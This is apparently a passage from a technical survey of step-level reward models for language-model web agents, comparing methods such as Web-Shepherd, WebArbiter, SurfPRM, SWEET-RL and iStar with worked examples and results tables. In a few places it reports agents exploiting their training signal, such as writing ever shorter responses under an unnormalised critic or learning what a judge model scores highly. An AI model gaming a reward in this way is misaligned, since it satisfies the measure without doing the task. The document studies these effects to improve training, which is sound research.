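It isn't realistic to restart or make thousands of practice purchases on a live website, but demonstrations require only one successful attempt at each task. In *WEB-SHEPHERD*, Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) used demonstrations to train what they describe as the first reward model built specifically to evaluate web navigation.

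Kim and colleagues trained annotators for three hours, then had them write tasks for 50 websites and complete those tasks in a browser that recorded every action. Reviewers discarded 15% of the data, leaving 851 tasks with 9,473 expert actions. Several language models then proposed alternatives to each expert action. Kim and colleagues kept up to five that differed from the expert's as rejected actions, for a total of 30,960.

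An action that differs from the expert's isn't necessarily worse. An expert might click on a search box before typing in it, while a model types in it straight away. Kim and colleagues wrote rules to filter out such cases. For example, a click on an unrelated element counts as wrong, but a click and a text entry on the same element don't count as a contrast if only their order differs. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the rules miss some valid alternatives. Shopping for a kettle would produce many of these, because a shop may list several red kettles under $30 and the expert can open only one at a time.

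These labels also change what the scorer measures. They mark the expert's action as better because the expert chose it, whether or not this agent could finish the task from there. If the expert takes a shortcut that the agent can't follow, the shortcut is still marked as better.

Web-Shepherd doesn't output a Bradley-Terry score. It first writes a checklist of subgoals for the task, a skill it learned from checklists that GPT-4o had written, many of them based on expert demonstrations. The items are deliberately broad, so "filter by colour" and "filter by price" become a single item, "filter the results", and the checklist doesn't require a particular order of clicks. The model then reads the checklist, the current page and a candidate action, writes feedback on the action, and judges each item with "Yes", "No" or "In Progress". The score uses the probabilities the model assigns to those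 words:

score = (1/L) Σ [P(Yes) + 0.5 × P(In Progress)],

where the sum runs over the L items on the checklist. Kim and colleagues generate five responses for each action and average their scores. The following table shows an invented example for two of the kettle steps, with the two probabilities in each cell given in the order "Yes", "In Progress".

| Checklist item | Open the $27 kettle | Open the $34 kettle |
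|---|---|---|
| Find red kettles | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Choose one under $30 | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.0, 0.2 |
| Place the order | 0.0, 0.1 | 0.0, 0.1 |
| Score | 0.50 | 0.37 |

Both actions get credit for the red kettles the agent found earlier. The score therefore tends to rise as a task progresses, much like an action value. Kim and colleagues plotted the scores of 30 successful and 30 failed attempts. The scores rose steadily in the successful attempts and stayed fairly flat in the failed ones.

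Kim and colleagues also trained a version of Web-Shepherd with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same data. It ranked actions less accurately, especially on websites outside its training data, and made little use of the checklist. This is compatible with Choudhury's result because both of his scorers output a single number, while Web-Shepherd writes out its assessment before scoring. Training Web-Shepherd without the checklist or without the written feedback also reduced its accuracy substantially.

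The test of whether the scores help an agent used the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite. At each step, the agent proposed five actions and carried out the one with the highest score. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Scorer | GPT-4o-mini as the agent | GPT-4o as the agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, given a checklist | 24.2 | 26.7 |
| Web-Shepherd, 3 billion parameters | 32.1 | 37.0 |
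| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 34.5 | 39.4 |

With the larger scorer, GPT-4o-mini completed 57 tasks instead of 39, and GPT-4o completed 65 instead of 52. The gain is about twice its standard error for GPT-4o-mini and about one and a half times for GPT-4o, so the evidence is stronger for the weaker agent. An agent can do worse with a poor scorer than with none. The right-hand column shows this for GPT-4o, but the middle column doesn't show it for either checklist-guided run. Without a checklist, GPT-4o-mini's own scores reduced its success rate to 15.8%. Kim and colleagues estimate that Web-Shepherd costs about a tenth as much to run as GPT-4o-mini.

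GPT-4o-mini's success rate also rose, from 23.6% to 27.9%, when the agent used the feedback to revise actions that scored lower than the previous step, though that gain is within the noise for 165 tasks. Kim and colleagues did not use Web-Shepherd's scores as rewards for reinforcement learning, citing the computation required.

Web-Shepherd's most common errors come from failing to predict an action's effects, misreading pages and using bad checklists. For example, it gave a low score to scrolling down when the information the agent needed was just below the visible part of the page. Some checklists required a filter that the website didn't have. *WebOperator* (2025), a system in which a web agent searches through possible action sequences, adopts Web-Shepherd's checklist scoring to rank actions before carrying them out.

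### WebArbiter's written comparisons

A checklist written at the start of a task can't cover everything the agent will find, so Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WebArbiter*, had their model generate its criteria at each step. They argue that single-number scores give a coarse signal with little basis in the web page, and that checklist scorers depend on brittle template matching. WebArbiter reads two candidate actions together, writes down the principles that matter in the current situation, compares the actions and picks the better one.

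On the kettle shop's results page, the model might write that the user set a price limit, that both links lead to red kettles, and that only one of them is within the limit. This gives a developer the model's stated reason for preferring the $27 kettle. The stated reason may not be what determined the verdict, but if the explanation gets a price wrong, the developer at least knows where to look.

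Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate justifications written by a stronger model, using 9,642 examples. In the second, it writes its own justifications for 18,921 pairs of candidate steps, and reinforcement learning rewards it when its verdict on which step is better matches the label. The second stage is meant to correct biases learned from the stronger model, because a persuasive justification gets no reward if its verdict doesn't match the label. However, if the label is wrong, training rewards the wrong verdict.

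Zhang and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter model, WebArbiter, beat GPT-5 by 9.1 points on their own benchmark of web actions. Agents it guided on WebArena-Lite had success rates up to 7.2 points higher than those guided by the best earlier web PRM. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of writing a justification, since Web-Shepherd also generates feedback before it scores a step. Unlike Web-Shepherd, WebArbiter generates its own criteria, evaluates both candidates together and has a second stage of training.

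A verdict on which of two steps is better is also less flexible than a score. Developers can pick one of five candidates with a knockout tournament of four comparisons, but if the verdicts are inconsistent, the result may depend on which candidates are compared first. DPO can use the verdicts directly, but reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, which developers would have to construct, for instance from the share of comparisons that a step wins.

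### Rejected steps that are too easy to spot

A scorer trained on expert steps and sampled alternatives learns whatever separates the two, including differences that have nothing to do with the task. Suppose the expert clicks on the $27 kettle and a weak model proposes clicking on element 999, which doesn't exist. The scorer can rank this pair correctly by checking whether the element is on the page, without reading any prices. If another alternative types text into a link, the scorer can reject it because links can't be typed into. Neither shortcut helps when a competent agent has to choose between two real links.

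Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *FROM TRAJECTORIES TO GROUNDED PREFERENCES* that only 24.19% of the pairs in WebArbiter's training data contain two actions of the same type, such as two clicks, that both target real elements on the page. The data also include the reasoning that accompanied each candidate action, so a scorer could learn to recognise a particular model's writing style.

Peng and colleagues' alternative, SurfPRM, takes its rejected actions from a map of each website. They built the maps from 854 successful demonstrations on 50 websites, from the same source as WebArbiter's. Each point on a map is a page element, such as a button or a link. An element's identification number may change when the page reloads, so they recognise it by its label and its position in the page structure. The maps connect each element to the elements it contains, and also connect elements that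 experts used one after the other.

For each expert action, six rules propose alternatives that are present on the current page. Two of the rules supplied 92% of the final data. One picks an element whose text resembles that of the correct element but is more than four connections away on the map. At the kettle shop, this might be a $34 kettle with nearly the same name as the $27 one. The other picks an element further from the last element the expert used in the task, such as an unrelated promotion. The remaining rules pick elements close to the correct one in the page structure, repeat an earlier action, take a later action too soon (such as pressing the search button before typing any words), or send the agent back to where it has been.

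A stronger language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then compared the actions in each pair without being shown the reasoning behind them. Peng and colleagues gave it up to five tries and discarded a pair only if it disagreed with the expert every time. The first explanation that supported the expert's action became the training text. This step removed 179 of 10,000 pairs and cost roughly $335, or about 3.3 cents per pair. In 74.60% of the remaining pairs, both actions were of the same type and targeted real elements. In most of the others, the expert's action was one that doesn't target any element, such as scrolling.

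The filter is lenient, because a model that agrees with the expert once in five tries may well consider both actions reasonable. Peng and colleagues checked 100 pairs from each dataset by hand and found that the action labeled wrong was valid in 12 of SurfPRM's pairs and 30 of WebArbiter's. Fewer than 2% of the candidate pairs failed the filter, so it evidently leaves in most of the bad ones. Even 12% is a lot of wrong labels for this loss, which changes the model most when the model confidently disagrees with a label.

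They trained six small models on each dataset, using about 10,000 pairs each time, and tested them on websites outside the training data. The next table shows the percentage of histories at which the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, preferred the right action to all four alternatives. It includes a control whose rejected actions come from the current page, without using the maps. The published average weights the three test sets equally, although the reported percentages imply that one contains only 30 histories and the others 201 and 212. The last column is a recalculated average that counts every history equally.

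| Training data | Real elements, same action type | Published average | Every history counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.3% | 33.4% |
| WebArbiter's | 24% | 43.5% | 44.7% |
| Control without maps | 76% | 42.0% | 46.5% |
| SurfPRM's | 75% | 51.3% | 49.0% |

The control had about the same proportion of closely matched pairs as SurfPRM but did little better than WebArbiter's data, which suggests that removing the obvious giveaways isn't enough. Using the maps gives an advantage of 9.3 points in the published average but only 2.5 points when every history counts equally, and a 2.5-point difference is too small to be sure of.

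The evidence for SurfPRM's data as a whole is stronger. When every history counts equally, all six models scored higher with it than with WebArbiter's data, by 0.9 to 10.6 points. The datasets differ in more than their rejected actions, so some of that gain may come from removing the candidates' reasoning or from the explanations GPT-5.6 Sol wrote.

SurfPRM also helped agents choose actions on WebArena-Lite. GPT-4o's average success rate over the five websites was 46.1% with a 9-billion-parameter scorer trained on SurfPRM's data and 38.2% with one trained on WebArbiter's. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 36.3% and 32.9%. But on GitLab, a site for hosting code, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 56.3% without a scorer to 41.2% with SurfPRM. Peng and colleagues think this is because GitLab's pages look different from the consumer websites in the demonstrations.

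In all of these comparisons, the WebArbiter baseline was trained only on the about 10,000 examples from the first stage of training. The full WebArbiter is also trained with reinforcement learning, so the results show that SurfPRM's data are better for imitation, but not that the resulting scorer is better than the full WebArbiter.

### Comparing an expert's transitions with the agent's own

Choudhury's InversePRM also uses demonstrations, but it compares what the expert does with what the agent currently does, without collecting alternative steps at the expert's histories. It needs no outcome reward, so nobody has to write a test for success, such as checking that the mug is hot and in the right cabinet.

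Its data consist of transitions, each of which contains a history s, a step a and the next history s′. Those from the expert get the label 1, and those from the agent's attempts, including attempts by earlier versions of the agent, get the label 0. For each transition, the current agent also proposes a next step, a′. The scorer predicts that the transition came from the expert with probability

P(expert) = sigmoid(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′)),

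where γ discounts later rewards. The expression in brackets has a specific meaning. Since Q is the total reward expected from a step onwards, subtracting the discounted total from the next step onwards leaves the reward for the step itself. The scorer is therefore learning a reward that is high for what the expert does and low for what the agent does.

Suppose the expert opens the $27 kettle. If the scorer gives this step 2.0 and the agent's proposed next step 1.2, then with γ = 1 the difference is 0.8 and the predicted probability is 69%. Training on this transition raises the score for opening the kettle and lowers the score for the next step. If the agent had produced the same transition, training would move both scores the other way. The Bradley-Terry loss compares two steps at the same history, but this loss compares steps at successive histories. Adding 5 to every checkout score would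 therefore change this loss, though not the Bradley-Terry loss, because it would change the implied reward for arriving at the checkout.

Choudhury tested the method on ALFWorld with 10,000 demonstrations from an 8-billion-parameter model that succeeds on 91.0% of unseen tasks. A 3-billion-parameter agent trained to imitate the demonstrations succeeded on 63.4%. When he instead used InversePRM to train a scorer and updated the agent with its scores, success reached 82.8% after one round and 86.6% after two. He attributes the gap to the fact that an agent that only imitates never learns what to do after a mistake takes it off the expert's path, while InversePRM lets the agent practise in the environment and scores its attempts to recover. Because the imitating agent had no such practice, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the scorer and how much from the extra experience.

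A fairer comparison is with an agent that also practised but learned from outcome rewards instead of demonstrations. Using 70,000 attempts, that agent reached 73.9% after one round and 85.8% after two. InversePRM improved much faster at first, but the final difference was negligible.

InversePRM could also suffer from the shortcuts that Peng and colleagues found in web data. The expert and the agent are different models, so the scorer can use any consistent difference between them, such as phrasing, to tell their transitions apart. Training the agent on those scores could teach it to sound like the expert. Judging by the success rates, this seems to have done little harm in ALFWorld, where commands are short and the expert is usually right.

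## Training the scorer on comparisons between whole trajectories

Comparing two complete attempts is often easier than comparing two single steps, because to compare steps a judge has to work out where each one leads. If one attempt ends with the purchase of a red $27 kettle and another with a $34 one, a judge can tell which went better by checking the orders, without evaluating any clicks. Developers can still train a step scorer on such comparisons if they assume that an attempt's step scores add up to a score for the whole attempt.

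### A preference between two sums

This assumption comes from Christiano and colleagues, whose reward model predicts people's choices from the total reward of each clip:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(Σ r(s, a) over A − Σ r(s, a) over B).

It is the Bradley-Terry model with a sum of step scores in place of each single score. Here are invented step scores for two attempts to buy the kettle.

| Step | Attempt A | Attempt B |
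|---|---|---|
| Search for "red kettle" | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Open a listing | 0.8 (the $27 kettle) | −0.2 (the $34 kettle) |
| Buy | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1.5 | 0.7 |

The totals differ by 0.8, so the predicted probability that the judge prefers A is 0.69. If the judge does prefer A, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37.

If we move 0.5 from opening the $27 listing to buying it, A's scores become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8. The total is still 1.5, so the probability and the loss don't change. The comparison constrains the difference between the two totals, but not how each total is divided among the steps. The gradient pushes every score in A up by 0.31 and every score in B down by 0.31, and these cancel only for the search, which both attempts share. If A had also included a pointless look at the delivery page, that step's score would have risen as much as the score for opening the right listing.

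Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues used short clips instead, so the credit for each judgment is divided among fewer steps. With clips, they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human time. For language-model agents, a program can often check the outcome, so comparing whole attempts takes almost no human time.

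They also assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, which limits how far one wrong label can distort the scores. If the total scores of two trajectories differ by 6 and a person picks the lower one, the ordinary loss is 6.0. With this assumption it is 2.95, because the model never gives either choice a probability below 5%.

### What decides which step gets the credit

Additional comparisons can help determine the scores of individual steps when a single comparison can't. Suppose the scorer has to give each kind of step the same score wherever it occurs, and attempts in which the agent checks the price and reads the reviews beat attempts with neither step 69% of the time. The two scores must then sum to 0.8. If attempts with only the reviews beat attempts with neither half the time, reading the reviews scores 0 and checking the price scores 0.8. But if the agent always does both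 steps or neither, the comparisons can determine only the sum of the two scores, however many there are.

Long histories rarely repeat exactly, so this depends on the network's inductive bias, its tendency to give similar inputs similar scores. A network that has seen thousands of products can learn to associate checking prices with success in general. It can also learn to associate long-winded reasoning with success if the successful attempts happen to contain more of it.

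Some ambiguity remains even with unlimited comparisons. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *SWEET-RL*, show that replacing every step's reward with its advantage leaves the trajectory loss unchanged, provided that the environment responds predictably. For example, a scorer could give the three steps of a successful attempt 0, 0 and 1, with all the credit for the purchase. Another could give them 0.3, −0.1 and 0.4. Those are the advantages if the agent's chance of success is 40% at the start, then 70%, 60% and finally 100%. The totals are 1 and 0.6, and the missing 0.4 is the chance of success at the start. It is the same for every attempt at the task, so it cancels when the scorer compares two of them. (The published proof omits this starting value, but the conclusion still holds.)

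Both scorers fit the data equally well, and an algorithm that maximises the total could use either. But only the advantages would help an agent choose its first step.

The problem is worse if the scorer can't see something that affected the outcome. Suppose an agent buying from an online shop sees screenshots, but the scorer reads a text log that omits pop-ups. A pop-up appears in half the attempts, and the agent presses Escape whenever it appears and at no other time. Every attempt succeeds. Two different shops could produce these same logs. In one, the pop-up blocks the purchase, so pressing Escape is useful. In the other, the pop-up is harmless, but pressing Escape without one empties the basket, so pressing it does harm on average. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, proves more generally that text histories, actions and outcomes can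 leave even the sign of a step's credit undetermined. An experimenter could determine the sign by restoring the same situation and trying both actions.

### Weighting steps by what surrounds them

A plain sum counts every step's score in full, although a judge may base the whole verdict on one moment. *Preference Transformer* (2023) gives each step a weight:

score of the clip = Σ w_t · r(h_t, a_t).

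The reward r depends on everything up to and including the step, and the weight w_t depends on the whole clip. If three steps have rewards of 0.2, −1.5 and 0.1, and weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the clip's score is the weighted sum, −1.17. Nearly all of that comes from the second step, which might be choosing the blue kettle. A scorer for language-model agents already takes the history as input, so only the weights are new for these agents.

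An attention layer computes the weights. *PEARL* (2023), a later paper on robot manipulation, gives the calculation. The network turns each step into a query, a key and a reward. For each step, it multiplies that step's query by every step's key and converts the results into shares that sum to 1. A step's weight is the average share it gets across all the queries.

*Preference Transformer* reports better results than earlier preference models on simulated navigation, locomotion and manipulation, and finds that the weights are high for the events that mattered to the human judges. But the weights don't remove the ambiguity. With two steps, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and rewards of 1 and 0 give the same total, 0.8, as weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and rewards of 0 and 1. An agent also can't use the weights to choose its next step, because they depend on steps it hasn't taken yet. The paper leaves the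 use of the weights in reinforcement learning to future work.

### Step scores from two sets of probabilities

More recent methods get a step's score from the probabilities that two language models assign to it. One is a fixed reference model, π_ref, and the other is a copy, π_θ, that developers train on preferences. The score, called an implicit reward, is

score(s, a) = β ln [π_θ(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)],

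where β sets the scale. The following invented numbers use β = 1.

| Candidate step | Reference probability | Trained probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the $27 kettle | 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.34 |
| Open the $34 kettle | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.39 |
| Search again | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.18 |

A step's score is positive if training made the step more likely and negative if training made it less likely. An unusual step can score well because the score depends on the change in its probability.

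DPO provides the reason for treating this ratio as a reward. *From r to Q* (2024) extends DPO from single responses to multi-step processes, treating each token as a step, and *2D-DPO* (2024) writes out the sum over a trajectory. The argument, in slightly different notation, is as follows.

1. Suppose an agent maximises its total reward minus a KL penalty, which charges it β ln [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] for each step.
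2. Let V*(s) be the most it can expect from history s onwards, after the penalty. If a step always leads to the same next history, s′, the best policy is π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp([r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)] / β). It raises the probability of steps that improve the agent's prospects.
3. Taking logarithms gives β ln [π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s).
4. When these terms are added over a trajectory, each V* in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. V* is zero at the end, so the sum is the total reward minus V*(s₀), the value at the start.
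5. Two attempts at the same task share V*(s₀), so it cancels in a comparison. The difference between their total rewards equals the difference between their summed log-ratios.

Developers can therefore train π_θ on pairs of trajectories by using the summed log-ratios in the Bradley-Terry loss, and then calculate a score for each step. The calculation leaves out the environment's responses because neither model generates them.

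The right-hand side in line 3 is an advantage that includes the penalty. This form also removes an ambiguity that an ordinary scorer has, because the probabilities at each history must sum to 1. As a result, π_θ can't add 5 to every checkout score or give all the credit to the purchase. If there were enough data to determine every trajectory's total, only one set of log-ratios would fit, but with only a handful of comparisons, the credit can still go to the wrong steps.

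The cancellation in line 4 also fails if the environment is random. Changes in value due to chance then stay in the score, as they do in Xi and colleagues' progress measure, so some steps score higher because of good luck and others score lower because of bad luck. *From r to Q* concludes that a language model always encodes the best action values for some reward function, but that may not be the reward function the developers wanted.

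A step's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the step's score can be divided among its tokens. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which studies models that write database queries, cites evidence that training on whole outputs can, to some extent, concentrate the credit on key tokens.

### SWEET-RL's critic sees the solution

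SWEET-RL (Zhou et al., March 2025) reduced the ambiguity by giving the scorer, which it calls a critic, information that the agent doesn't have. Suppose a user asks for a function that compares names, and the agent asks whether capital letters matter. The question's value is hard to judge from the conversation alone. A critic that can read the finished code, including a line that converts names to lower case, has much better evidence that the question is useful.

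ColBench is a set of tasks in which an agent works with a simulated user for up to ten rounds. In the programming tasks, the agent gets a vague description of a Python function and has to ask for the missing details. A language model that can read the reference code plays the user, and the agent succeeds if its function passes ten hidden tests. In the design tasks, the agent writes a web page, and the simulated user describes how it differs from a reference page. The score is the similarity between images of the two pages. There are about 10,000 training tasks of each kind, with 1,000 test tasks for programming and 500 for design.

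The critic's score for a turn is the average log-ratio of its tokens:

A(o_t, a_t, c) = (1/L) Σ ln [π_θ(token | o_t, earlier tokens, c) / π_ref(token | o_t, earlier tokens, c)],

where o_t is the history, c is the reference solution and L is the number of tokens in the turn. Training has two stages. First, Zhou and colleagues pair a better and a worse attempt at the same task and fit the critic with the Bradley-Terry loss on the summed turn scores. Then, at each turn in the recorded conversations, the agent proposes 16 responses and the critic ranks them. They draw a preferred response from the top half and a rejected one from the bottom half, and train the agent on such pairs with DPO. The agent never sees the reference solution, and the second stage needs no new conversations.

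The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-4o for comparison. "Multi-turn DPO" applies the loss for pairs of trajectories directly to the agent, without a critic.

| Agent | Programming: passed all tests | Design: win rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no further training | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| Trained to imitate successful attempts | 28.2% | 38.6% |
| Multi-turn DPO | 34.4% | 42.8% |
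| SWEET-RL | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o, no further training | 40.4% | 50.0% |

The six-point gain over multi-turn DPO in programming is nearly three times its standard error, which counts only the noise from the choice of test tasks. The gain in design is less certain. It also doesn't test the log-ratio formula, because the design critic had to read images and so used a different model with an ordinary numerical output.

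Most of the programming gain seems to depend on the reference solution. When the critic couldn't see it, SWEET-RL's success rate fell to 31.2%, no better than multi-turn DPO's. The study shows that a well-informed critic can assign credit usefully, but gives little reason to expect the same from a critic that sees only what the agent sees. Developers who have a pass-or-fail test but no reference solution would lose this advantage.

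Replacing the log-ratio with an ordinary numerical output gave a success rate of 36.2%. Without the division by L, the agent learned to write shorter and shorter responses, and its success rate fell to 3.6%. SWEET-RL needs a fair amount of data, and did worse than multi-turn DPO when both had only 3,000 training samples.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the standard policy-gradient update stays correct on average when it uses the true advantage with hidden information. But they train their agent with DPO and a learned critic, so the proof supports using hidden information more than it supports the method they tested.

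### iStar trains the scorer alongside the agent

SWEET-RL learns from a fixed set of conversations. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes iStar, a method that instead keeps updating the scorer on the agent's latest attempts. iStar first appeared in September 2025.

In each round, the agent makes eight attempts at the same task. A program or a judge model rates the outcomes, and the ratings are used to pair better trajectories with worse ones. The scorer, a second language model, learns from these pairs through the trajectory loss. A step's score is β times the log of the ratio between the probability the scorer gives the step and the probability the agent's latest snapshot gives it. The snapshot is the reference model, so the reference changes as the agent does.

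Liu and colleagues then subtract the average score of all the steps in the eight attempts from each step's score and divide by the standard deviation. They add the resulting step advantages to the outcome advantages and update the agent with the sum. A useful step can get a negative score. For example, if the agent already opens the right listing 90% of the time and the scorer gives that step a probability of 80%, the log-ratio is negative.

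They claim that the trajectory loss is equivalent to a Bradley-Terry model with a step-wise reward function. That justifies calculating step scores from comparisons between whole trajectories, but it doesn't show that each score measures what its step contributed. Zhang's survey treats probability ratios like these scores as proxies for credit unless researchers check them against real continuations or interventions. The derivation also applies a result for tokens, whose transitions are predictable, to environments that can respond unpredictably.

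Liu and colleagues tested iStar on three tasks:

- WebShop, the simulated shop that Xi and colleagues also used.
- VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can get one permanently stuck.
- SOTOPIA, in which two language models converse, each with a private social goal, and a judge model rates how far each achieves it.

The next table compares iStar with other ways of training the same 7-billion-parameter models. GRPO and the closely related RLOO use only outcome rewards. PRIME scores individual tokens, and GiGPO compares steps taken from identical states. The figures are success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs, with the reported spread.

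| Method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 21.5 | 14.1 |
| GRPO | 80.1 ± 1.7 | 85.6 ± 2.8 |
| RLOO | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 86.3 ± 0.6 |
| PRIME | 81.5 ± 1.8 | – |
| GiGPO | 84.1 ± 3.9 | 85.9 ± 2.6 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 ± 2.8 | 91.7 ± 1.2 |

Adding iStar to RLOO clearly helped on both tasks. iStar's lead over GiGPO on WebShop is within the spread, but GiGPO works only where attempts pass through identical states. On WebShop, iStar reached RLOO's final score with about half as many training updates. Liu and colleagues report each method's best validation score, so all the figures are probably somewhat too high.

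Single runs suggest that scoring whole steps works better than scoring tokens. On WebShop, success was 76.6% with RLOO alone, 82.0% with token-level scores and 89.1% with step-level scores. Adding the step scores to the outcome reward before computing advantages gave only 81.3%. The method is also sensitive to the weight on the step advantages. A weight of 1 gave the 89.1%, while weights of 0.5 and 2 gave 79.7% and 78.1%, only slightly above RLOO alone.

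The SOTOPIA gains are smaller than the paper suggests. On the hard scenarios, Llama-3.1-8B's average goal score rose from 7.92 with GRPO to 8.06 with iStar when the model talked to itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. These are gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale, or relative gains of about 2% and 7%, not the 14% and 48% that the paper reports. The larger gain is well outside the spread between runs, but a judge model provides both the training signal and the test score, so some of that gain may come from learning what the judge scores highly.

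On SOTOPIA's hard self-chat scenarios, an agent trained directly on trajectory pairs with multi-turn DPO scored 6.68 even when the training used fresh attempts, far below the 7.92 reached with GRPO. The same loss was more useful for training a scorer to supplement outcome rewards than for replacing those rewards.

### Step pairs from tree search

An earlier paper, *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), trains the same kind of log-ratio score on pairs of steps that share a history. It finds these pairs with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many branches of a task and keeps an average outcome for each.

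The search starts from the beginning of a task and repeatedly follows the branch with the highest value of

V(s) + √(η ln N(parent) / N(s)),

where V(s) is the branch's average outcome so far, N counts visits and η = 2. The square root favours branches that the search has rarely tried. Suppose it has visited the kettle shop's results page ten times. Opening the $27 kettle has an average outcome of 0.6 over seven visits, and searching again has 0.3 over two. The formula gives 1.41 and 1.82, so the search tries searching again. When it reaches the end of a branch, it samples five new steps, plays them out and updates the averages along the path.

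After up to 30 rounds, Zhai and colleagues take the path to the best outcome. At each history along it, they pair the step taken with the alternative that has the lowest estimated action value. Because the loss compares only those two steps, an unrelated step elsewhere in the attempt can't receive the credit. They train a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the pairs, and at each step the agent takes the candidate with the highest log-ratio.

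The scorer was also trained on pairs of whole trajectories, which gives an unusually direct measure of how much the ambiguity hurts the agent's performance. The table shows the average WebShop reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, for an agent based on the small model Phi-3-mini.

| Training pairs | 1 candidate | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 7 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
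| Whole trajectories | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

When the scorer chooses among five candidates instead of being given only one, training it on whole trajectories yields about two-thirds of the improvement that training it on step pairs does. The scorer trained on whole trajectories must therefore have learned a good deal about which steps matter, even though its labels never identified those steps. The two-thirds figure is rough because the test set has only 100 tasks.

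The step-trained scorer also helped agents that hadn't produced its training data. GPT-4o-mini's WebShop reward rose from 0.49 to 0.64 and GPT-4-turbo's from 0.58 to 0.64. On new pairs from the original agent, the scorer scored the right step higher 83% of the time in WebShop but only 67% in HotPotQA, where the agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia. Zhai and colleagues attribute the lower figure to HotPotQA's all-or-nothing reward and to stopping each search at the first full success. A step may then get a low value because the search tried it only once and that attempt happened to fail. More rounds of search would improve the estimates, but each one requires resetting the environment.

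## Testing the scorer before training on it

A scorer can fit its training labels and still give wrong scores to a new agent's steps. Training an agent is a slow way to discover this, so developers first test the scorer using only a file of labelled steps, then run the agent in its environment, and finally train the agent briefly.

### Ranking steps the scorer hasn't seen

The cheapest test uses histories from outside the training data. Each comes with one good step and one or more bad ones, and the developers count how often the scorer prefers the good step. Kim and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind, WebRewardBench, alongside Web-Shepherd. It contains 707 histories from Mind2Web, a set of expert demonstrations on many websites, and 69 from WebArena's simulated sites. Each history has one preferred action and four rejected ones, along with a reference checklist for the task. There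 are three metrics:

- Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the preferred action's rank.
- Step accuracy is the share of histories at which the preferred action gets the highest score.
- Trajectory accuracy is the share of tasks in which the preferred action gets the highest score at every step.

Suppose buying the kettle takes three steps, and the scorer ranks the right action first, second and fourth out of five. The mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3 = 0.58, step accuracy is 33% and trajectory accuracy is zero. Random ranking would give a mean reciprocal rank of 0.46 on average, so 0.58 is only 0.12 above chance.

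Zhang and colleagues built a larger benchmark, WebPRMBench, to test WebArbiter. Of its 1,150 histories, 707 come from Mind2Web, 201 from WebArena, 212 from WorkArena (office software) and 30 from AssistantBench (open-ended tasks on real websites). Each history again has four rejected actions. Pairwise accuracy counts each comparison separately, while "best-of-N accuracy" counts a history as correct only if the right action beats all four. No agent acts in this test, and the second metric is the same as step accuracy for a scorer that outputs numbers, so this report calls it step accuracy below.

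Step accuracy, the stricter metric, is more informative than pairwise accuracy. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 have almost the same pairwise accuracy (82.6% and 82.1%), but their step accuracies are 56.9% and 65.5%. GPT-5's errors are concentrated in fewer histories, so it picks the right action more often.

WebArbiter's step accuracy is 74.6%, but most of its lead over GPT-5 comes from Mind2Web, the source of its training data. Peng and colleagues therefore leave Mind2Web out. The table gives step accuracy on the other three sets. The last column and WebArbiter's average are recalculations.

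| Scorer | Average of the three sets | Every history counted equally |
|---|---|---|
| WebArbiter, 7 billion parameters | 69.6% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68.7% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B trained on SurfPRM's data | 68.3% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5 | 66.5% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.9% | 68.2% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 33.1% | 34.2% |

With 443 histories, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so the top five scorers are too close to rank. Each picks the wrong action in about three of every ten histories.

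Developers should test the scorer on whole websites held out of training, because testing on random held-out steps can miss a serious failure. When Zhang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to their scorer without first teaching it to imitate written justifications, its step accuracy rose from 39.2% to 86.0% on Mind2Web but fell from 42.8% to 35.8% on WebArena.

Scores also depend heavily on how a benchmark's builders chose the rejected actions. Web-Shepherd is nearly perfect on the WebArena histories in WebRewardBench, but its step accuracy is only 43.9% on those in WebPRMBench. The two benchmarks use different rejected actions, though WebRewardBench also supplies reference checklists, which may account for some of the gap.

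### Benchmarks for agents that use tools

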